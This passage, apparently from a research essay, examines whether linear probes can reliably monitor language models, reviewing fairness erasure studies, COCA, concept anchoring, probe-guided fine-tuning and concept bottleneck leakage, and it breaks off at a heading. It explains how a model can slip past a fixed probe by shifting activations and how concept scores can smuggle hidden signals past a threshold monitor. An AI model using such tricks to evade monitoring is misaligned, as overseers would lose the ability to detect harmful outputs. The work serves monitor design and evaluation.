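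Distances between word vectors are not the same thing as readability by a probe, so this history is only indirect evidence about monitors. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, did use a probe. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from online biographies, using either the original data or data they had altered to reduce bias. They scored how easily a probe could extract gender from the activations (higher is easier). For bias, they took the difference between women and men in how often the model recognised each profession, and correlated it with the share of women in that profession. They then froze each model's activations and retrained only its last layer, on the original data:

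| Data used to train the model | Ease of extracting gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the bias, while gender stayed almost as easy to extract. Removing gendered words made gender much harder to extract but hardly changed this measure of bias. Another experiment kept RoBERTa's activations fixed and trained only the last layer on the data balanced by dropping examples, which gave a bias of 0.15. Two last layers can therefore receive identical activations and depend on gender to very different degrees, and no probe on those activations could detect the difference.

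The probe did help predict how retraining the last layer would affect bias. In the model trained on fewer examples, gender could still be extracted, and most of the bias came back after retraining. Across all the models, the ease of extracting gender explained 5% of the variation in bias before retraining and 30% after. In the pronoun task, it explained 82% even before retraining, so readability and reliance can be closely correlated in some applications. When a company updates a model, the new version might use readable information that the old one ignored.

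### Representational and empirical fairness

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of making classifiers fairer in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. A model is representationally fair if an attacker can't recover the protected attribute from its activations, and empirically fair if it is equally accurate for each group. Their attacker was a small neural network, so it could also detect the attribute when it was encoded nonlinearly. They measured empirical fairness by taking the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly identified each class, then combining these differences into one average gap.

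One task was to decide whether a tweet was happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in standard American English were sad, so dialect was a tempting shortcut. The test data had no such pattern. The other task was to predict professions from biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. These are the results for five training methods, with the gaps in percentage points:

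| Method | Dialect recovered | Gap, tweets | Gender recovered | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

FairBatch, which adjusts how often training draws on each group, gives the clearest comparison. The attacker recovered dialect about as well as it did after ordinary training, but the gap between the groups fell by three-quarters. Contrastive training, which mixes the two groups' activations, hid gender better than any other method but left the largest gap in the biographies.

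Gate is a different kind of exception because it gives the classifier the protected attribute as an extra input. It also trains the classifier on balanced data, so the classifier can use the attribute to treat the groups more equally. A small gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the attribute.

Shen and colleagues also report correlations between representational and empirical fairness of 0.072 for tweets and $-0.222$ for biographies. They calculated these from simulated samples based on five training runs of each method, so a different choice of methods could have changed the figures. The comparisons between individual methods are better evidence. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) came to the related conclusion that the associations researchers probe for between groups and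 value-laden words can be independent of how fairly a model performs.

### What the impossibility results assume

Some researchers hoped to transform data once so that any classifier trained on the result would be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this can't work in general. Each of their theorems depends on strong conditions, so it is sometimes easy to read too much into them.

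The first theorem concerns demographic parity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. For any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, such as a minimum income for a loan, there is a population in which everyone accepted belongs to one group and everyone rejected belongs to the other. No transformation of the data can prevent this unless it leaves only rules that accept everybody or reject everybody. The theorem assumes that the designer doesn't know the population in advance. Demographic parity can be guaranteed for a known and fixed population.

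The second theorem holds even when the population is fixed. It concerns equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in each group, and covers two different tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree. Lechner and colleagues show that transformed data can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks, and make every possible classifier fair for both, only if the two groups have the same share of positive cases in each task. The fairness condition means that the perfect classifier for loans must also be fair when used to predict degrees, and vice versa. The theorem does not cover cases that allow some inaccuracy or only certain classifiers.

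They also prove that two features can each be perfectly fair alone and maximally unfair together. The four clusters described earlier are an example if the label is group membership instead of harm, since neither coordinate alone reveals the label but the two together do. Checking one feature at a time therefore can't certify that a representation is fair.

These results don't prove that a reliable monitor is impossible. The theorems concern protection against every classifier that anyone might build, whereas a monitor has to work for only one model, whose later layers stay the same until the next update. But the first theorem's point about populations still applies, since a monitor's results on one set of requests don't guarantee similar results on an attacker's requests.

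### Recent work in medical imaging

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved a different limit. When test data come from the same source as training data, removing an attribute can't be both effective and harmless. They call removal effective if it takes out information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for the diagnosis. They assume that ordinary training encodes an attribute only when it helps with the diagnosis, so removing that information must lose something useful for it.

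That assumption is doubtful for real networks. Ravichander and colleagues' sentence-comparison networks encoded tense even when it could not help with the task, and removing such information could in principle be harmless. Still, Jones and colleagues trained models 660 times on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, and their results agree with the theorem. When training and test data were alike, training the models to hide the attribute left accuracy about the same or reduced it, in both groups and for all 11 pairings of dataset and attribute.

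They then added bias to the training data only. Hiding the attribute helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias changed how the disease looked in that group and the attribute was easy to predict from the images. When the attribute was hard to predict, hiding it could lower accuracy by tens of percentage points. They suggest that a hard-to-predict attribute is more entangled with the signs of disease. A single axis in the activations may be just as hard to separate from nearby axes.

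In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) looked for reliance on a protected attribute by comparing the model under examination with two others, one trained to predict the disease from balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute. For all three models, they ranked the regions of the image by their influence on the output. If the examined model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the balanced model would suggest, the examined model may be using a shortcut. On photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the resulting scores tracked how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in training.

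This kind of audit is useful when a doctor can't see the shortcut, as with a patient's sex in a brain scan. The evidence is correlational, however, because two models can depend on the same region for different reasons. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions is a more direct test, and Achara and colleagues found that it could narrow accuracy gaps between groups.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

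The best evidence that linear directions can matter for decisions comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked language models to screen job applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

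Karvonen and Marks fitted a difference-of-means direction for each attribute on a separate set of short artificial scenarios, and rescaled it for how much each coordinate varies. While the model ran, they edited the activations at every token and every layer. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. Every activation ends up at the same neutral point along the direction. Simply setting the component to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

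In four open models, the edit always reduced the differences to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was the college in a candidate's alumni network, although the artificial scenarios had not used colleges. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The models were still screening candidates, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the smaller differences.

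The experiment shows that changing a linearly readable quantity can change what a model decides. Shen's results on tweets also suggest this. INLP removed only linear information, so a nonlinear attacker could still recover dialect, but the gap fell by more than half. The models' explanations would have been much less informative. When Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or gender, the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

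The result depends on the model and the method. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan had earlier erased a subspace for race in two smaller models, but this cut bias by only about half and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks also edited every layer, while a monitor usually reads one. They aimed to change decisions, not to remove every trace of race and gender, so their success doesn't mean that the models had no other way to use that information.

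### From average gaps to single events

Fairness studies measure differences between groups over many decisions, while a monitor has to catch individual events. Reliance on an attribute can cancel out in an average if it helps a group in some decisions and hurts it in others. Suppose researchers change only the race signalled on 1,000 résumés. If 50 candidates get an interview only when they appear to be Black, and another 50 only when they appear to be White, the two versions of the résumés have identical interview rates, even though 100 of the decisions depended on race.

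A monitor also has to meet a higher standard. Reducing a gap in interview rates from 12 percentage points to 1 is a large improvement for applicants, but a monitor that misses 1% of 10,000 requests for help with a cyberattack lets 100 through, and one may be enough to do serious damage. Attackers can also try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that work, while job applicants don't usually search for résumés that defeat an edit to the activations.

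These differences weaken the X-ray experiments less than the hiring result, because the experiments only have to show that models in which an attribute is equally readable can rely on it to very different degrees. The hiring result would support the claim that no other route exists only if the edit had stopped race from affecting any individual decision, including those where the effects cancel out in the average.

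## Training a concept to be linearly readable

Brown and colleagues apparently made age easier to read in their X-ray models without making the diagnosis depend on it. Other researchers have since tried to control how a network represents a chosen concept. They didn't set out to test the reverse proposal, but their experiments are relevant to parts of it.

### Concept Concentration

In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to make language models safer by using linear methods to erase harmful concepts from the activations. They argue that this often works poorly because the boundary between harmful and harmless requests is curved, so deleting a few directions either leaves part of the harmful concept in place or damages the model's ordinary abilities. Their remedy, COCA, retrains the model to make the boundary simpler.

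COCA rewrites the responses in the training data into a fixed format with tags around each part. The model learns to name the concept behind a request, judge whether it is harmful, and only then reply. If someone asks for a phishing email as part of a short story, the response might identify the concept as fraud, explain that the fictional setting doesn't make a working phishing email harmless, and then refuse.

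The rewritten data made models safer. When Yang's team trained Qwen-2.5-7B on it instead of the original data, the success rate of attacks fell from 40.0% to 16.8%, and the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. After COCA training, attacks on LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, although PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies, succeeded 17.1% of the time. Naming the specific concept seems to matter, because every type of jailbreak the team tested succeeded more often when they replaced every named concept with a generic phrase about violating ethical guidelines.

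A linear harm concept is only one possible explanation for these changes in behaviour. After COCA training, the model writes down the concept before it replies, so every later token can attend to those words. The written analysis could improve the reply even if the activations for the request were no more linearly separable than before.

### What COCA's proof covers

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that COCA makes harm linear. They treat the model as having a concept head, which scores the activation for harm, and a reply head, which produces the response. In simplified notation, training minimises the sum of two losses:

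$$L = L_{\text{concept}}(s, z) + L_{\text{reply}}\big(g(h, s),\, y\big), \qquad s = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

Here $z$ is the concept label, $y$ is the desired reply, $g$ is the reply head, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to a corollary, this training concentrates the harmful concept in a linear subspace, where a linear eraser can remove it.

The proof constrains only covariance, which measures linear association, so it doesn't show that all the information about harm moves into that subspace, where a linear monitor could read it. In the example of four clusters with a readable copy, the label is $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless. Its covariance is 0.8 with the copy, $x_3$, and zero with $x_1$ and $x_2$. All the covariance therefore lies along one direction, but the product $x_1 x_2$ still determines the label.

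The proof also assumes that activations vary about equally in every direction. The four clusters meet this assumption exactly, since each coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, so the assumption doesn't rule out the problem. The result is less secure because the proof replaces the sigmoid with a straight line and leaves out the part of the reply loss's gradient that passes through the concept score. That part would let mistakes in the reply correct the score.

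A more basic weakness for monitoring is that the loss doesn't require the reply to depend on the score $s$, because the reply head also receives the whole activation $h$. Suppose further training makes $x_3$ equal to the product $x_1 x_2$ every time. One model might read $x_3$ to compute $s$ and base its reply on $s$. Another might compute the same $s$ but ignore it and work out the reply from $x_1 x_2$. Both models name the concept correctly and give the right reply on every training example, so they have the same loss. Their replies differ only when something changes $x_3$ without changing the product, as an attacker might. A reply head that received only $s$, as in a concept bottleneck, could not bypass $s$ in this way.

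Real models may well take the second route. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes answer requests they represent as harmful. Training a model to state the concept before replying probably strengthens the connection between the concept and the reply, but the loss doesn't require the reply to depend on the score.

### A counterexample to the impossibility theorem

Yang and colleagues motivate COCA with a theorem that perfect nonlinear erasure is impossible without destroying useful information. They consider any function $r$ that edits an activation $v$ so that the result is statistically independent of the concept. In its simplest form, their measure of the edit's size is

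$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(v) - v \rVert^2$$

which is the mean squared distance that the activations move. According to the theorem, every such edit has a larger $J$ than replacing all activations with their mean, unless the edit is itself constant. The best way to erase a concept would then be to erase everything.

An activation with two coordinates disproves this. Let $v = (a, b)$, where $a$ is the concept, $b$ is something harmless, and each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. All three edits in this table make the result independent of the concept:

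| Edit | Result | $J$ | Is $b$ still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with the mean | $(0, 0)$ | 2 | No |
| Delete $a$ | $(0, b)$ | 1 | Yes |
| Delete $a$ and reverse the sign of $b$ | $(0, -b)$ | 5 | Yes |

Deleting $a$ keeps everything else and moves the activations less than the constant edit does, which contradicts the theorem. The error in the proof is the step from independence to the claim that $r(v)$ must be constant once the concept is known. Independence requires only that $r(v)$ have the same distribution for each value of the concept. In the example, $b$ is $+1$ half the time for both harmful and harmless requests, but it still varies within each group.

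The last row shows that $J$ is also a poor measure of lost information. Reversing the sign of $b$ moves the activations a long way, yet a probe can recover $b$ by reversing its own weight. Experiments on real activations support this. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports tests of erasure methods on four datasets, including the online biographies. Its new method did better on the main task after erasure, but not because it kept the activations close to the originals. Changing their geometry could even make it easier to separate the task from the concept.

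If an activation contains nothing except the concept, any edit that makes it independent of the concept must have a constant output. If harmless information is correlated with harm, erasing harm completely will usually remove some of the harmless information too. Neither limit makes useful nonlinear erasure impossible in general, and the theorem of Simai and colleagues gives conditions under which an eraser can keep all the other information.

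The abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still describes erasure as infeasible in the general nonlinear setting, and the project's web page, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, gives the same theorem. COCA's results against jailbreaks don't depend on the theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a harm concept must be linear before anyone can control it.

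### Sparse Concept Anchoring

A developer who searches a trained model for a concept can't be sure of finding every copy. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead decide before training where the concept should go. They then delete that part of the network to test whether the network depends on it.

Their networks are autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. The network scales each compressed activation $\hat{z}$ to length 1. For an example labelled "red", training adds a penalty of

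$$1 - \hat{z} \cdot \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the chosen direction, also of length 1. The penalty is 0 when the activation points along $\hat{v}$ and 2 when it points the opposite way.

A second penalty stops activations from bunching together. It takes the cosine similarity of every pair of activations in a batch, raises it to the 100th power and averages the results. A similarity of 0.99 becomes 0.37, while 0.9 becomes almost zero, so only near-duplicates add much to the penalty.

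The method needs very few labels. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%, carried the "red" label, and Fraser and Wielopolski assigned the labels with deliberate noise. Training could place the other colours wherever helped with the task. All 60 training runs of the basic version, which they call anchored, produced the intended arrangement.

They tested two ways of removing red. Suppression deletes the activation's component along the red direction while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write to and read from the red dimension. The table gives the increase in mean squared error when the network rebuilds each colour:

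| Network and edit | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchored, weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Isolated, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isolated, weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A random colour would give an error of about 0.33, because pure red has the values $(1, 0, 0)$ and the average squared distance between a random number from 0 to 1 and either end of that range is $\tfrac{1}{3}$. So after weight ablation, the network rebuilt red no better than picking a colour at random would.

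In the anchored network, weight ablation also ruined cyan, because nothing had stopped the network from using the red dimension for other colours. The isolated version adds penalties that push every example away from that dimension, and cyan then survived ablation. The penalties are strong early in training, to clear the dimension, and weaker later, when the anchor pulls red into it.

This ablation tests dependence better than a probe's accuracy does. It also avoids a problem with the truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, where the information was still readable after the probe's direction was deleted. If the colour network had kept a second usable copy of red, it could still have rebuilt red after the ablation. It couldn't, so the fourth claim behind the reverse proposal, that no other route to the behaviour exists, seems to hold for red in this network.

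However, the anchoring penalty is probably only part of the explanation. It encourages the network to place red along $\hat{v}$ but doesn't penalise a copy elsewhere. The narrow middle of the network leaves little room for a copy, because all the decoder's information about the colour passes through four numbers scaled to length 1. These can vary in only three independent ways, which is exactly how many a colour needs. A language model has more room for copies, because its activations have thousands of coordinates and information can also travel through other tokens and layers.

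The table also shows the networks, out of 60 for each version, in which the edits were most selective. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted how much the edit damaged that colour, with 1 being perfect. The score averaged 0.95 for suppression in the anchored networks and 0.86 for weight ablation in the isolated ones, where it also varied much more from run to run.

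A later post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, names transformers as the most pressing next step. It leaves open whether a transformer would bypass an anchored concept through its residual connections, or by attending to input tokens where the concept appears. z0u's follow-up project, *SCA2*, aims to test this in a small transformer that mixes colours. One planned experiment would test whether suppression can stop the model from completing "red + blue =" while it can still judge whether "red + blue = purple" is true. The project leaves language models for later stages, and sycophancy is the leading candidate for a first safety concept.

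### Probe-guided fine-tuning

COCA and Sparse Concept Anchoring encourage a model to represent a concept in a convenient form. Probe-guided fine-tuning, from September 2026, trains a model to stop producing activations that a probe labels as harmful or dishonest. Researchers then check whether the concept is still readable.

The researchers behind *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, began with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed by abliteration, which deletes the direction associated with refusing. The other was an early Mistral model that had no moderation to begin with. They fitted probes to activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts. During training, the model wrote its own answers to prompts, the probe gave each token a score $z(h)$, and the loss for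 that token was

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z(h))$$

This penalty is zero once the score is $-1$ or lower. A second penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's answers. The training included no examples of refusals.

When the researchers left the probe fixed, training failed. The probe loss fell to zero, but every model's average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 with every type of probe. StrongREJECT grades how much harmful help a reply gives, from 0 to 1. An earlier workshop abstract, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, attributes this failure to models moving their activations across the probe's fixed boundary while still encoding harm linearly.

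A simple shift is enough to do this. Suppose the probe gives harmful activations a score of 2 and harmless ones a score of $-2$, and training moves every activation far enough along the probe's direction to lower its score by 3:

| | Before | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Score for harmful activations | $2$ | $-1$ |
| Score for harmless activations | $-2$ | $-5$ |
| Loss for harmful activations | 3 | 0 |
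| AUROC of the old probe | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful activations above the old threshold of 0 | 100% | 0% |

The loss is now zero, but later layers could compensate for the shift and produce the same harmful replies. A new probe with its boundary at $-3$ separates the classes perfectly. The old probe's AUROC also stays at 1, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would not notice that the monitor had stopped raising alarms.

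Updating the probe removes this shortcut. After each change to the model, the researchers ran the labelled texts through it again and adjusted the probe to the new activations. If all the activations have shifted, the probe's boundary shifts too. The model then does better by making the activations for its own replies more like those for harmless texts.

Harmfulness fell considerably with updated probes. The researchers selected versions of the models that kept at least 95% of the original average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. These versions were also hard to make harmful again by abliteration, which raised the ordinary Llama model's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the selected models' scores by between $-0.03$ and $+0.07$.

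Training Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty also improved its honesty score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of 16 nonlinear probes, and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The model's answers remained coherent, and it often challenged a false premise in the prompt.

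The models trained on harmfulness explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model instead said that a "bomb" can mean a flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The models may therefore have become less harmful partly because they lost the ability to answer such requests coherently, though their scores on ordinary tests barely changed.

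### What readability after training leaves open

The researchers fitted new linear probes to the selected models and tested them on 250 new texts per class. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

| | Mistral, harm | Llama, harm | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

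This is good evidence against the idea that training on a probe must make a concept unreadable. The harm columns also show that readability reveals little about behaviour. Before training, Mistral and the abliterated Llama complied with harmful requests, and a linear probe could read harm with an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89. After training, they complied far less, but the AUROC was about the same. After training against fixed probes, the models remained harmful, and new probes could still recover harmfulness.

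The concept probably stayed readable because training did little to discourage the model from representing it that way. The loss applied to activations for the model's own replies, while the probes learned from a fixed set of labelled texts. A model could write fewer harmful replies and still represent harm in other people's writing readably. The AUROCs in the table are about recognising harm in a text, which is a different task from deciding what to write.

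They therefore can't show what drives the harmful replies that remain. Suppose a trained model still gives harmful help on 10 of 100 test prompts, through some route that doesn't affect the probe. The 250 harmful test texts include none of those replies, so the AUROC would be 0.87 whether the probe caught all ten or missed them all. Even if a developer added the ten replies to the test and the probe ranked them all below every harmless text, the AUROC would fall only to 0.84.

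A monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 also misses many harmful texts. If the scores for harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless texts catches just under half of the harmful ones.

A developer could collect the harmful replies that the trained model still writes and check whether a new probe flags them at the threshold in use. If it does, the deletion and refit tests described earlier could show whether the replies depend on what the probe reads. If it doesn't, the model has another way to produce harmful replies, even if the probe's AUROC on the labelled texts is high.

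Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probes on the model's own replies, which is closer to what a monitor does. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond less toxically to toxic comments. For each comment the model wrote five responses. A probe or a text classifier picked the most and least toxic, and training taught the model to prefer the least toxic one. The probe only chose between finished responses, so this training didn't push directly on the activations. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic:

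| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC, older probes not used in training | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity was easier to read after training with probes than after training with a text classifier, which didn't use the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on a probe favors keeping the features that the probe reads. The evidence is thin because they ran each experiment once and measured toxicity rates on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four replies. The AUROCs are probably noisy too, since new probes should do at least as well as older ones but did worse after training with the classifier.

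They also penalized toxicity in the activations directly, by adding a fixed probe's toxicity score to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Training on these comments without the penalty raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while training with it raised the share to 35%. New probes could still read toxicity with an AUROC of at least 0.957.

These probes work on the model's own replies, but they don't show what caused the toxic ones. Each probe reads the average activation over all the tokens of a reply, including those that come after the model has written an insult. It could therefore succeed by recognising the insult, as a text classifier would, whatever led the model to write it. A monitor that has to stop a reply before it does harm needs an earlier signal.

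### The dispute over training on internals

AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone should train models on what interpretability tools find inside them. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly means "optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this objection and accepts that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends a limited form of it.

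In March 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave the name "The Most Forbidden Technique" to training a model on what developers' tools reveal about how it produces its outputs. He argued that developers should train only on the outputs. They need the tools to discover misbehaviour, and training on what the tools reveal could teach a model to hide it.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) replied to critics of the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each piece of training data, then intervening to change what it learns. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, points out that several safety groups already work on similar methods. He doesn't know whether using them on the most advanced models would be good overall,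 but he thinks they could help a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out.

Nanda also sees little immediate risk, because adding model internals to the training systems of leading AI companies would take a lot of engineering. A commenter asked whether a company could do it in post-training, the shorter stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Probe-guided fine-tuning does this and works on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how hard it would be at the scale Nanda had in mind.

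The experiments so far don't support a ban on every use of probes in training. Training with updated probes improved behaviour and left the concepts readable. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the method that trained only on outputs, as Mowshowitz recommends, seemed to reduce readability the most. But these experiments used small models and fairly mild optimisation, and Mowshowitz is most concerned about capable models under strong pressure to score well. Whether probe-guided fine-tuning is robust to stronger optimisation is an open question, according to its developers.

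The reverse proposal breaks Mowshowitz's rule, but it puts less pressure on a model to hide the concept because it rewards the model when the probe succeeds. Fraser and Wielopolski defend anchoring in a similar way, saying that it puts no pressure on a network to avoid representing a concept and only encourages the network to represent it in a particular place. This defence is less clearly right for their isolated version, which starts by pushing every example, including red ones, away from the red dimension. A larger network might then store red somewhere else and keep that copy.

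Another objection applies even if nothing pushes the model to hide information. In a comment on Nanda's post, one critic argues that safety researchers need interpretability tools as a held-out test of whether a model is aligned. If a linear probe can read the concept of harm in a model that nobody trained for readability, the model must have formed that representation while learning something else, which is some reason to think the model uses it. After training for readability, the probe should succeed even if nothing else in the model uses the representation it reads. A new probe at a later layer wouldn't be an independent test either, because the residual stream carries the readable representation forward. The developer would have to rely on tests that the training didn't reward, such as changing the readable representation while the model runs and checking whether the model's answer changes.

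## Making the model's output depend on the monitored variable

Training a model to make a concept readable doesn't require it to use the readable representation. A developer could instead constrain what the model uses. A concept bottleneck does this through the architecture, by computing the output only from a list of concept scores. Interchange intervention training does it through the training objective, by training the model to change its output when a chosen internal variable changes.

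### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A concept network $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept scores $c$, and an output network $\psi$ turns the scores into the output $y$:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers. A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from those scores alone. Every training example needs concept labels as well as the correct output, and training minimises one loss on the concepts and another on the output. The output network is often a weighted sum, so a user can see how much each concept contributed.

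A bottleneck is appealing for monitoring because the output network can read only what passes through it. In the earlier model with two copies of the same variable, a bottleneck that passed on only the monitored copy would prevent the other copy from affecting the output. COCA lacks this protection because its reply head can bypass the concept score.

An operator who monitors only one concept can still miss harmful output, because the output depends on all the scores together. Even with "harmful" at 0, the output network might write an attack if "computer code", "passwords" and "step-by-step instructions" have high scores.

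### A concept score of 0.91 or 0.97

A more serious problem is leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), following Margeloiu et al. (2021) and Mahinpei et al. (2021), defines leakage as information about the target that passes through the concept layer but isn't in the concept labels.

Suppose a model has one concept, "about hacking". Half the requests about hacking come from attackers, whom the model should refuse, and half from network defenders, whom it should help. The label is "present" for both groups, so it can't tell them apart. But the score is a number between 0 and 1, and training can hide a second bit in it. Let the concept network give defenders 0.91 and attackers 0.97, and let the output network refuse with probability $\sigma(100(c - 0.94))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid:

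| Request from | Concept label | Score | Monitor with a threshold of 0.5 | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Present | 0.91 | Present | 5% |
| Attacker | Present | 0.97 | Present | 95% |

Training strongly favors this. Giving defenders 0.91 instead of 0.97 raises the average concept loss on these requests by about 0.03 but lowers the output loss from 0.69 to 0.05.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this kind of leakage as

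$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the exact score and $c$ is the yes-or-no concept. Among the hacking requests, knowing that the concept is present leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the right response, and the exact score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

The same trick is more dangerous at low scores. Scores of 0.03 and 0.09 both count as "absent", so a model could write an attack when the score is 0.09 without triggering the monitor.

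Rounding the scores before they reach the output network closes this channel, since 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial datasets whose concept labels were designed to be uninformative about the target. A model with exact scores was still highly accurate, which was possible only through leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy dropped to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative labels.

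High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that improves its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". According to the paper, leakage doesn't directly hurt performance, so a developer can easily overlook it.

### Measuring leakage

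*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced two scores for leakage. One measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the target than its true value does, and the other how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four architectures, with one training run each:

| Architecture | Extra information about the target | Extra information about other concepts |
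|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model looks best only because it predicts the target from the image, not from its concepts. A model can therefore have a leakage score near zero and still bypass its concepts completely.

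Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their leakage measure also depended on the choice of classifier. Another check is to retrain the model with shuffled concepts. If the model relies on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on an image dataset with ten classes. The model proposed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* showed no sign of leakage on this test, so leakage isn't inevitable, at least in image classifiers with complete concept labels.

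### The residual channel in Steerling-8B

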